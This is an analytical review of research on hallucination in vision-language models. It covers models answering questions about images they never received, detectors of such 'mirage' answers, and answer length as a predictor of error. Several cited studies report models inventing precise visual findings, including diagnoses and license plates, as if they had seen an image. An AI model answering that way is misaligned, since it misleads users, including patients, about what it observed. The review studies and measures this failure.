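| | Human rewriters | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
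| **Invented stories that the classifier then took for real** | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| **Real stories that the classifier then took for invented** | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| **Change in score when making invented stories seem real** | +0.81 | +2.26 |
| **Change in score when making real stories seem invented** | −2.96 | +2.57 |

People raised or lowered the score as the task required. Llama raised it in both cases, so its rewrites looked more like real memories even when the task called for the opposite. When the researchers asked it to paraphrase, with no mention of deception, the classifier still labeled 35.4% of the invented stories as real. Some of that change would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers had chosen stories the classifier was especially confident about.

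If a model adds features typical of real memories by default, those features are poor evidence of real observation. However, the experiment covers only one model and one classifier, and the score also depends on words about thinking. Llama used fewer of these, which would raise the score even if spatial detail stayed the same.

### Whether the theory applies to models

A person who has visited a room can describe it from memory, while a liar who has never been there has to invent the details. A language model has no memory of a visit, and it writes "a nodule in the left upper lobe" by the same process with or without an image. An image changes the model's input, so it can change which details the model writes, but reality monitoring gives no reason to expect more details with an image than without one.

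People who make up a story also have reasons to leave out details, because inventing them takes effort and an investigator can check each one. A model can produce an exact location as easily as a vague one, and it doesn't face an interrogation in which a simpler story would be safer. GPT-5's report on the missing X-ray also included spatial detail.

The amount of spatial language in an answer depends heavily on the question. A model can hardly answer "Where is the lesion?" without a spatial word, but it can answer "Is the heart enlarged?" without one. People's answers also vary with the question. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, both liars and truth-tellers gave more spatial detail when they could anticipate the question, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they gave.

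If a model makes more mistakes on location questions, spatial words may predict errors in a pooled set of answers only because they show which questions are about location, like the cue in the tax and geography example. If the model is unusually good at location questions, spatial words will predict correct answers in the pooled set instead.

In a description of an image, a spatial phrase is also a claim that can be false. If a model writes "the cup is left of the plate" and the cup is on the right, the phrase is itself the error. HalLoc, a dataset of hallucinations in model output, includes such relation errors. More spatial claims give a model more chances to make at least one mistake. If each claim has the same probability p of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a description with n claims contains an error is

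P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a description with two claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with ten claims has about a 40% chance. Descriptions with more spatial language would then contain errors more often, even though each claim would be just as reliable as one in a shorter description. The number of claims would therefore help a reader judge whether a whole description is free of errors, but not whether a particular claim is correct.

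Reality monitoring predicts more spatial detail in accounts based on real observation. However, each added detail is another claim that could be wrong, so descriptions that contain an error should also tend to have more spatial detail. Both predictions could be true, because an answer can be based on observation and still contain an error. A study that put ungrounded answers and factual errors into one category might find no overall effect, even if spatial words were less common in the former and more common in the latter.

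### A direct test of spatial words

None of the lie-detection studies described here counted spatial words in a model's own answers and compared the counts with correctness or grounding. The experiment by Pfründer and colleagues comes closest, but Llama was rewriting human stories and the outcome was a classifier's label. These studies therefore don't show whether spatial words help a reader judge a chatbot's answer.

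A more direct experiment could use several hundred chest X-rays on which radiologists have marked every finding and its location. Researchers would ask a vision-language model the same questions with the correct X-ray, with another patient's X-ray and with no image. Only some of the questions would ask for a location. The researchers would collect several answers to each question and report separately how often the model said that the image was missing or declined to answer.

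Software could count the spatial expressions, as long as people checked a sample for words used in non-spatial senses. Radiologists who didn't know the condition would mark each answer as correct or incorrect and each spatial claim as true or false.

For grounding, the researchers would compare answers written with the correct X-ray and answers written without an image. For correctness, they would compare right and wrong answers written with the correct X-ray. Both comparisons would use answers to the same question about the same patient. The answers written with another patient's X-ray would show whether spatial language increases with any image, even the wrong one.

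If the effect were as small as the average for human accounts, d = 0.25, researchers would need about 250 independent answers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more in total if they collected several answers per question. They should also test whether spatial words improve prediction beyond answer length alone, since longer answers can contain more of them.

Finally, the researchers should repeat the test with an instruction to describe every location precisely. If answers written without an image then contained as many spatial words as those written with one, any earlier difference would have depended on the instructions. In that case, a reader who can't see an operator's system prompt couldn't tell whether spatial words were a sign that the model had seen an image.

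## Answers about images the model never received

The wording of an image description can't show whether the model used the image or guessed from the question. If researchers remove the image, they know in advance that every visual detail in the answer is invented, so nobody has to judge whether the answer is grounded.

The test shows clearly only whether an answer is based on an image, not whether it is correct, because clues in the question can still make an invented answer correct. It also covers an extreme case, and a model that describes missing images may still use the images it does receive.

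### How often models describe a missing image

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and license plates. They sent the models only the text of each question. GPT-5 then judged, from each response alone, whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

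The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all had average mirage rates above 60%. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised most rates to between 90% and 100%. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' own chat interfaces, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" brought them back to similar levels. These models date from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

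Many of the invented answers contained precise detail. Gemini-2.5-Pro described yellowish deposits on a retina and placed them "superior and temporal to the macular center". Gemini-3-Pro located a stroke in the left side of a brain and read a Texas license plate as "BYR 3342". In reality monitoring, sensory and spatial details like these are associated with real memories. But Asadi and colleagues did not count such details in answers written with and without images, so the examples don't show whether they are equally common in both.

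The invented medical findings also leaned toward disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing image, including skin photographs and heart tracings. The model named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal findings or refused. The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment and asked for a final diagnosis, which probably encouraged the model to name a disease. The diagnosis keeps changing when the request is repeated, which an operator might notice but a patient who reads only one report can't.

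### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos, first with the images and then without them. They defined the *mirage score* as the share of a model's accuracy that remains:

Mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks. Lucky guesses raise this ratio, called the mirage score, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the images hardly mattered. On yes/no questions, a model that is 70% accurate with images would have a mirage score of 71% if it guessed at random without them.

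A fairer measure subtracts the accuracy c expected from guessing:

Share kept above chance = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

Asadi and colleagues give the necessary counts for three of the models. The table applies this correction to two benchmarks with five answer options, MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions), assuming that guesses are correct 20% of the time.

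| | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MicroVQA, GPT-5.1** | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| **MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro** | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| **MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro** | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| **MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1** | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| **MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro** | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
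| **MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro** | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

The models still do much better than chance without images, so the main finding holds, but the effect is smaller than the headline figure. The counts also conflict with the claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts may come from a different run than the headline figures.

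How much accuracy models keep without the image depends heavily on the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on questions about 540 images. On the original questions, the models were right 40–69% of the time with the image and 5–9% without it. On harder questions written for the study, their accuracy without images was also in the single digits. The models may explain part of the contrast with Asadi and colleagues' results, since larger ones know more and can guess better from text.

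The effect varies even within one benchmark. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images barely changed the scores on some tasks and lowered others by up to 60 percentage points. Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout. Many of the scores that barely changed came from models giving the same common answer every time, which takes no visual reasoning.

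Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. But if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, so the text of many discarded questions may contain no useful clue. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter had already removed the questions GPT-5.1 answered correctly without the images, so this score is weak evidence of how well the model uses images.

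### When the prompt admits that the image is missing

In another comparison, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. Among 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, it did worse in 23 when told to guess, better in five and equally well in two.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model works differently when it behaves as if it can see an image, and can then use hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it is openly guessing. That is possible, but the added instruction also asked the model to write down its reasons, which may have changed its answers. The experiment didn't separate the two effects.

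Whatever the cause, openly admitted guesses were less likely to be correct in this experiment than answers written as if the model had seen an image. Candor was therefore a misleading guide to accuracy. A reader who trusted the supposed observations more would have favored the more accurate answers while mistakenly believing that they were based on an image.

### A text-only model that answers questions about X-rays

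To test how well a model could answer from text alone, Asadi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model that can't process images. It has about 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with every image removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

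*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested five general models on 500 four-option ReXVQA questions and found an average accuracy of 61% without the X-rays and 74% with them. This is strong evidence that the questions give away many of their answers, even to models that were not trained on them.

The text-only model's win over radiologists means less. The human readers in *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) were three radiology residents, who were still in specialist training. They each read the same 200 cases and scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. The text-only model took a much larger test, after being trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind. It had picked up patterns in how these questions are written, which are no help in reading an X-ray.

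The model also wrote explanations for its answers. Asadi and colleagues describe these as "indistinguishable" from the human-written reference explanations. That description has two problems.

Pal and colleagues produced the reference explanations by having GPT-4o turn radiologists' X-ray reports into bullet points, then into questions, answers and explanations. GPT-4o did not receive the images, although the reports described what radiologists had seen in them. The text-only model therefore learned to imitate another language model's summaries, which is easier than imitating a radiologist's own account of an image.

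Another problem is that the claim that the two kinds of explanation are "indistinguishable" seems to rest on inspection. The methods describe no test in which readers tried to tell them apart without knowing which was which. The same applies to the statement that frontier models' descriptions show no noticeable differences with and without images. A blinded test would give radiologists and a trained text classifier a mixture of explanations for the same questions and measure how often they identified the source. An AUROC near 0.5 with a narrow confidence interval would support the claim. The published examples support the weaker claim that a model that cannot process images can write a plausible visual explanation.

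### A search for mirages in the model's activations

The missing-image test does not show whether a model ever ignores an image it did receive. *Mirage Probes* looks for such cases in the activations of two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, on three benchmarks. It also tests whether the wording of the answers alone is enough to find them.

The researchers began by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times. The model under study then answered all five versions, both with and without the image. They labeled the answer written with the image by comparing it with the answer written without it:

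- The answer is "mirage-like" if both responses give the same answer and their word counts have a cosine similarity above 0.7.
- It is "non-mirage-like" if the response without the image says that it can't answer or is unsure because the image is missing. A program finds these statements by searching for set phrases.
- All other cases are ambiguous, and the main experiments leave them out.

These labels are only a proxy for whether a model used the image. A model may guess correctly that a patient's lungs are clear without the X-ray, then give the same answer with the X-ray because the image shows clear lungs. That answer would receive the mirage label even though the model used the image.

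If the five versions of a question produced at least one answer of each kind, the researchers paired one of each, so that both answers concern the same image and nearly the same question. A larger unmatched set includes answers to different questions.

Finally, the researchers trained probes on the activations and a Naive Bayes classifier on the text. Naive Bayes learns how common each word and each pair of neighboring words is in the two kinds of answer. It scores an answer by adding up the evidence from the words it contains:

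Score(y) = log P(y) + Σ log P(g | y)

Here y is the label, and the sum runs over the words and word pairs g in the answer. The classifier picks the label with the higher score. The table compares its accuracy with that of a linear probe on the model's main stream of activations. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Accuracy | Text, matched training | Linear probe, matched training | Text, unmatched training | Linear probe, unmatched training |
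|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ovis, VQA-RAD** | 61.9% | 75.0% | 75.4% | 68.1% |
| **Ovis, MMMU-Pro** | 57.7% | 65.0% | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| **Ovis, MedXpertQA** | 66.7% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| **Qwen, VQA-RAD** | 59.1% | 72.0% | 77.1% | 61.4% |
| **Qwen, MMMU-Pro** | 54.8% | 57.8% | 81.5% | 65.1% |
| **Qwen, MedXpertQA** | 45.5% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 63.2% |

With unmatched training, word counts beat this probe in every row. Probes on other parts of the network did better in some rows, but their published scores are overstated because they are the best test results among many candidates. Word counts therefore carry a good deal of information about the labels. Much of that information probably reflects the question, because some questions lead the model both to answer in a particular style and to admit when the image is missing.

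With matched training, the text classifier drops to between 45% and 67%, and the linear probe outperforms it in every row. *Mirage Probes* concludes in its abstract that this rules out confounds in the wording, but its limitations section says only that the baseline rules out one class of them.

Naive Bayes does not measure length directly, and a better text classifier might find a signal that it misses. It also had very few examples from which to learn about thousands of possible word pairs. The matched sets contained between 202 and 314 examples per benchmark for Qwen, but only 98, 48 and 18 for Ovis.

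The researchers trained on matched pairs but tested on answers from the larger unmatched set, using at most 100 at a time for the probes. With 100 answers, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, so a lead such as 68.0% over 66.7% is too small to show that one method is better. The paper states that the linear probes beat the text classifier for every part of the network, but in its detailed results a probe on Ovis scored 63.3%, below the text classifier's 66.7%.

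The labels also pose a problem because they were built from text. One label requires two responses to have similar word counts, and the other requires particular phrases. Either rule can favor answers of a certain length or format, and a probe could learn to detect that length or format instead of whether the model ignored the image.

### Why the strongest probe is hard to interpret

The most accurate probe in *Mirage Probes* reached 96–97% on VQA-RAD with matched training. It uses the difference between two sets of activations:

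Δh = h(with image) − h(without image)

To calculate this, an operator has to run the model again without the image, which someone who has only the finished answer can't do.

The second run also helps determine the label, because an answer counts as non-mirage-like when the response without the image admits that the image is missing. The activations from that run contain information about the same response, so the probe could score well by detecting the admission. A program that applied the labeling rules to the text of both responses would be 100% accurate by construction. Naive Bayes on a single response is therefore not a fair baseline for this probe.

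The paper also hypothesizes, mainly from differences between benchmarks, that there are two kinds of mirage. The model either answers from clues in the text or internally forms something like a false image. Even if this is correct, both kinds could produce the same sentence.

### Which phrases differed

*Mirage Probes* also counted groups of phrases in the answers, which gives a more direct test of hedging as a sign of grounding. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each group appeared in mirage-like answers than in non-mirage-like ones.

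| | Hedging, unmatched | Hedging, matched | References to the image, unmatched | References to the image, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ovis, VQA-RAD** | −22.4 | −2.0 | +8.7 | −2.0 |
| **Ovis, MMMU-Pro** | −7.6 | −16.7 | +7.1 | +4.2 |
| **Ovis, MedXpertQA** | −7.1 | 0.0 | +10.6 | +11.1 |
| **Qwen, VQA-RAD** | −14.3 | +3.6 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| **Qwen, MMMU-Pro** | +8.4 | −4.5 | −3.8 | −0.6 |
| **Qwen, MedXpertQA** | +4.9 | +1.0 | −32.0 | −4.0 |

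On VQA-RAD, hedges were less common in mirage-like answers from both models. The gap for Ovis was 22.4 points, which gives an AUROC of about 0.61 if a reader treats a missing hedge as suspicious. The gap almost disappears among matched answers, so it probably came from differences between questions.

References to the image were 32 percentage points less common in Qwen's mirage-like answers to MedXpertQA but 10.6 points more common in Ovis's, so a reader who learned the cue from one model would be misled by the other. The matched figures for Ovis come from very few answers, and nobody counted spatial words separately, but these results don't suggest any phrase that identifies mirage-like answers across models.

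### A judge that reads only the answer

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* offers a better test of how much a reader can learn from the text. Each question appears with its correct image, with a black image, with a wrong image from the same field (such as another patient's X-ray) and with a wrong image from a different field. The last three pairings are invalid, so a model should say that it can't answer.

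Two automated judges decide whether a response is a mirage. The text-only judge uses Asadi and colleagues' instructions and reads only the response. The image-aware judge also gets the question and a short caption of the image the model received. It checks whether the response acknowledges a problem with the image, whether it describes what the image shows, and whether it describes the subject of the question as if the image showed it.

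Two people then labeled 420 responses to invalid images. They could see the images but didn't know the judges' verdicts or which version of the model had written each response. A third person settled their 99 disagreements. The table gives each judge's agreement with the final labels as Cohen's kappa.

| | Black image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, different field | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
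| **Text-only judge** | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| **Image-aware judge** | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The text-only judge works well for black images because the text of a response is enough to show whether it mentions the problem. This also lends some support to the mirage rates on Phantom-0, although those questions came with no image at all and a different model judged the answers.

The text-only judge has much more trouble when the model receives the wrong image. It labeled 49% of these responses as mirages after weighting, compared with 25% for the human labelers. Better instructions could fix some of these errors. The current ones ask about a missing image, so the judge often fails to credit a statement such as "this image does not show a colon".

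Other errors can't be fixed without access to the image. Sometimes a model receives the wrong picture and describes it. According to the image-aware judge, 154 responses from the untrained model did this without mentioning a mismatch, and the text-only judge labeled 137 of them as mirages. Those descriptions were based on the image the model received, but that can't be determined from the text alone.

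The text therefore shows whether a model *admits* that evidence is missing. It doesn't show whether a plain assertion rests on any evidence.

The image-aware judge is also far from perfect. It labeled 39% of the responses as mirages, and its agreement depends on whether garbled responses count as mirages. If they do, its overall kappa rises to 0.84 and the text-only judge's rises to 0.65. The image-aware judge has the higher kappa under either rule.

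### Why ordinary training tolerates a model that ignores images

The same paper gives a mathematical reason why models can learn to answer without looking. During training, a model receives an image V and a question Q, and it loses points according to how little probability it gave to the correct answer A. The average number of points lost is the *training loss*. The paper compares the best possible model with the best model that ignores every image:

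Loss(ignores images) − Loss(best) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image. Their difference is the mutual information between the answer and the image, given the question. A model that does not use the image therefore loses only the information about the answer that the image adds to the question.

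Suppose the question is "Is there a fracture?" and the correct answer is no for 99% of the X-rays in the training data. A model that ignores the images can assign a 99% probability to "no" every time. Its average loss is 0.08 bits, compared with zero for a model that reads every X-ray perfectly. If half the X-rays showed a fracture, the average loss from ignoring them would be at least 1 bit. Training therefore does little to make a model use the images when the questions alone make the answers easy to predict.

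This penalty probably varies widely in practice. For the five general models mentioned earlier, images added only about 1 percentage point of accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM but 77 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. These gains don't measure mutual information directly, but they show how much the benchmarks differ.

The result shows only that the loss barely penalizes a model for ignoring the image when the image adds little. It doesn't prove that training produces such models. According to the paper, ordinary training data also contain no examples with missing or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn how to handle them. It may then answer as if it had received the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. This would explain the invented heart attacks and melanomas if images of disease are more common in the data than normal ones, but the paper assumes this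 mechanism without demonstrating it.

### Training models to admit the problem

The proposed remedy is to train models to decline questions paired with black or wrong images. Across 15 trained versions of ten models, the share of invalid images that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, according to the image-aware judge. However, the trained models also declined some questions paired with the correct image. Four trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined between 3.5% and 25% of these questions.

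Such training makes the wording more informative. Before it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.4% of questions with the correct image and produced a mirage for 73.9% of black images, so an answer without an admission was only 1.3 times as likely with the correct image as with a black one. After training, the average rates were 85.2% and 0.4%, a ratio of about 200. For wrong images from the same field, the mirage rate was 24.4%, so the ratio was only about 3.5.

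How much readers can infer when a model doesn't admit that it can't see an image thus depends on how the company trained the model, which most readers don't know. It also depends on the prompt. An instruction to answer directly from the image, without explanation, raised the untrained model's mirage rate from 45% to 90%. The instruction to base statements on visual evidence lowered the rate to 31%, although it raised the rates of nearly all the models that Asadi and colleagues tested. The results may differ because the models were different, or because one study supplied invalid images and the other supplied none.

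### Detectors that inspect the image

An operator who has the image can compare it with the question before trusting any answer. The models CLIP and SigLIP represent images and texts as points in a shared space, where a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a dog". If the image and the question are far apart, the image is probably the wrong one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compared this check with several others on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using AUROC to measure how well each one separates invalid images from correct ones.

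| Method | What it examines | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP similarity | Image and question | 0.921 |
| CLIP similarity | Image and question | 0.853 |
| Activation probe | The model's state before it answers | 0.853 |
| Semantic entropy | Agreement in meaning among ten answers | 0.604 |
| Prompt agreement | Agreement between answers to two prompts | 0.589 |
| Lexical entropy | Agreement in wording among ten answers | 0.564 |

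The similarity checks don't use the answer, yet they do far better than methods that compare several answers. A model can give the same invented answer every time, so agreement is a poor sign that the image was valid. SigLIP's AUROC is 0.992 for black images but falls to 0.808 for wrong images from the same field, because a question about one chest X-ray fits most others about equally well.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, developed a more detailed check. It divides the image into small patches and finds the ten that best match the question at each layer of CLIP's network. The method expects the match to grow stronger in later layers if the image is relevant. It combines the following measures:

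Alignment score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late match + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

The late match is the average over the later half of the layers, the gain is how far the late match exceeds the average over the earlier half, and the slope is the overall trend. If the score is too low, the system withholds the answer.

Miah and colleagues report that 14 models had mirage rates of 57.3–75.0%, which the check reduced to 7.5%. These rates are shares of all inputs, including those with the correct image. Three quarters of the inputs were invalid, so a model with a 75% rate answered all the invalid ones, and a 7.5% rate means that the check let through a tenth of them.

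The check also sorted inputs into three groups (related, unrelated and blank) with 83.5% accuracy. Besides the invalid inputs it let through, it therefore misclassified another 9% of inputs. Some of these errors were probably confusions between unrelated and blank images, which do no harm because the system withholds the answer in both cases. If all of them were rejections of correct images, the check would have rejected 36% of the correct images.

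These detectors check whether the image suits the question, not whether the answer is grounded in the image, so a correct X-ray passes even if the model ignores it. An operator can test whether the model used the image by replacing it and asking again. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a wrong image from the same field, its answer changed for 87% of 500 questions. A changed answer shows that the image affected the output, but the original answer could still have misdescribed the image.

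## Length and storytelling as predictors of error

Length is a better sign of error than hedging. Hedges had an AUROC of 0.56 in the study by Sadi and colleagues, while length reaches nearly 0.7 on short factual questions and higher on some medical ones. How useful length is to a reader depends on why longer answers are wrong more often.

### Length compared with more complex detectors

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on about 11,600 questions from three collections. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The study compared three scores based on length with established detectors, including these three:

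- Perplexity measures how improbable the model found the tokens it wrote.
- Semantic entropy sorts repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over different meanings.
- Eigenscore measures how much the model's activations vary between repeated answers.

The table gives the average AUROC over the three collections.

| Score | What it needs | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
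| Length of the answer | One finished answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length | Several answers to the question | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of lengths | Several answers to the question | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers to the question | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | Activations from several answers | 0.747 | 0.694 |

A reader with a single answer can compute only the first score. On Mistral, it matches Eigenscore and beats perplexity, but on Llama it does worse than all three established detectors. If lengths were normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.68 would mean that a cut-off flagging 10% of right answers would catch about 27% of wrong ones.

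The study counted refusals as hallucinations, although readers can recognize a refusal without a detector. Including refusals may have made length a better predictor of error, because the correct answer to a trivia question is often just a name, and a sentence explaining that the model doesn't know is longer.

More seriously, many earlier evaluations used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, and marked an answer wrong if it shared too little wording with a reference answer. A long correct answer contains many words that the reference lacks, so it can fail for its length alone. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens were consistently marked wrong, whether or not they were true. When the researchers repeated the sentences of Mistral's answers four times, without adding content, the measured AUROC on one collection rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

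Detectors that track length score higher with ROUGE labels. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. On one dataset, its AUROC for Mistral fell from 0.873 with ROUGE labels to 0.669 with GPT-4o-mini's judgments.

Some correlation with length is harmless, because any score that identifies wrong answers will also tend to pick out longer ones. *The First Token Knows* (2026) checked for this with a score based on the model's confidence in its first token. On one set of questions, the score's correlation with length for Llama shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 after controlling for correctness. Correctness can't explain Eigenscore's correlation with length in the same way, because length and Eigenscore each predict errors so weakly that correctness would produce a correlation of only about 0.1 between them.

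### Length or the type of question

Length appears to be an even stronger predictor of error in medical imaging. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave six models 856 chest X-rays and asked three questions about each, producing 15,408 answers. A keyword program compared each answer with findings extracted from the radiologist's report and marked the answer as hallucinated if it added a finding or left one out.

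Hallucinated answers averaged 1,297 characters, while clean ones averaged 402. Length had an AUROC of 0.782, and a cut-off at 745 characters flagged 68.7% of hallucinated answers and 10.7% of clean ones. The cut-off's likelihood ratio was 6.4, compared with 2.2 for the hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted.

However, the three questions differ greatly in length and difficulty. The table averages the published error rates over all six models. The lengths exclude BiomedCLIP, which lists findings that match the image instead of writing prose.

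| Question | Answers with an error | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Is there evidence of a particular finding? | 33% | 299 |
| Describe all the findings | 87% | 1,515 |
| Give a differential diagnosis | 95% | 1,876 |

The 745-character cut-off falls between the lengths of a typical yes/no answer and a typical report, so it mostly separates one kind of question from the others. The published rates are enough to calculate how well question type alone predicts errors. The calculation ranks the questions in the same order as the table.

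| AUROC | Answer length | Type of question alone |
|---|---|---|
| All six models | 0.782 | 0.84 |
| InternVL2 | 0.908 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.898 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.881 | 0.89 |

A radiologist who knows what the model was asked could therefore do about as well without looking at the answer's length.

Wang and Li also report an AUROC of 0.843 for a logistic regression that uses only length. Adding the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the number of findings in the X-ray raised the AUROC by 0.015. They conclude that length captures most of the predictable risk, but the gain could be small because length already indicates the type of question. The 0.843 is also puzzling, because a regression on a single feature only rescales it and should have the same AUROC as raw length. The regression may have used a different subset of the answers.

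As a predictor of error, length had an AUROC of 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for open descriptions and 0.449 for yes/no questions. These figures still pool six models. For diagnoses, BiomedCLIP's lists averaged 128 characters and 79% contained errors, while the other models wrote at least ten times as much and erred 97–99% of the time. Knowing only whether an answer came from BiomedCLIP gives an AUROC of 0.77, so most of the 0.789 may reflect the difference between BiomedCLIP and the other five models.

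Pooling the six models may also have lowered the yes/no figure. Qwen2-VL gave short answers (207 characters on average) and was wrong 65% of the time, largely because it tended to answer "no" when most of the findings were present. LLaVA-NeXT's answers were nearly twice as long, and it was wrong 21% of the time. Length might still help separate right and wrong yes/no answers from the same model, but a reader who applied one cut-off to all six models would do slightly worse than guessing.

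### From 27% to 85%

In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) divided 1,959 Llama-2-13B answers from the RAGTruth dataset into fifths by length. People had marked the unsupported passages in each answer. The share of answers with at least one such passage rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. As a predictor of whether an answer contained one, length had an AUROC of 0.75.

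An editor who can check only one answer in five would do better to check the longest ones than to choose at random. About 85% of the longest fifth contain an error, compared with 57% of answers chosen at random. More than a quarter of the shortest fifth also contain an error.

Within each fifth, length was barely better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57. The overall trend could still be real, because answers within a fifth differ little in length. RAGTruth also mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data, so some of the trend may come from differences between tasks. But Volodichev and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.702 for length on the question-answering part alone, so task differences can't explain all of it.

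The other three tasks Agnimo and colleagues tested show how much the result depends on the setting. The figures are averages over three models.

| Task | What counts as an error | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | At least one unsupported passage | 0.69 |
| Short factual questions | A wrong answer, with refusals left out | 0.61 |
| Long encyclopedic answers | Too few supported claims, or too many unsupported ones | 0.49 |
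| Questions about things that don't exist | Failing to say so | 0.70 |

On short questions, length predicts error less well here than in *The Illusion of Progress*. Refusals may have contributed to the earlier result, which would help explain the gap, but the questions and models also differ. The long answers had little room to vary in length, with more than 99% of Llama-2-13B's reaching the 256-token limit.

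### Five claims and forty claims

The simplest reason for the link is the one given earlier for spatial claims, that each added claim is another chance of an error. Suppose each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, and an answer counts as wrong if it contains any false claim. The chances of a wrong answer are

5 claims: 1 − 0.97⁵ = 14%

40 claims: 1 − 0.97⁴⁰ = 70%

Length can predict which answers are wrong even if all claims are equally reliable, whatever the length of the answer. If half the answers have 5 claims and half have 40, it does so with an AUROC of 0.79.

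Knowing that a long answer contains an error does little to help a reader find it. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, learning that a 40-claim answer has at least one false claim raises that chance only to 4.3%. For a 5-claim answer, the chance rises to 21%.

RAGTruth has this kind of label. Of the 1,110 Llama-2-13B answers with an unsupported passage, unsupported text made up less than a quarter of the tokens in 1,020.

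Length also affects whether people notice errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants answered questions after reading a model's response. When the response was wrong, they had an estimated 25% chance of answering correctly if it was short, 54% if it was medium-length and 31% if it was long.

### Whether later claims are less reliable

If claims in longer answers are also less reliable, an answer's length helps somewhat to predict whether each claim is correct. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. They split each biography into single facts and checked these automatically against Wikipedia and Google Search. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 words. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell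 from 98.1% to 96.9%.

The number of claims matters more than this decline in accuracy. Suppose a 100-word biography makes 10 claims and a 500-word one makes 50. At the shorter biography's error rate of 5.5% per claim, the chance of at least one error rises from 43% to 94%. Using the longer biography's higher rate of 9.5% raises that chance only to 99%.

Zhao and colleagues found little sign that the decline happens because errors snowball, a common explanation based on the fact that a model writes each sentence to fit what it has already written. An unsupported fact made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, and the effect then disappeared. When they put a wrong birth date in the first sentence and had GPT-4o continue, 91.2% of the later facts were supported, compared with 90.8% after the correct date. But little else in a biography depends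 on the exact birth date, so an early mistake in a calculation or a diagnosis could cause more later errors.

The amount of preceding text didn't matter much either. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% accurate whether it followed 100 words on their early life or 400.

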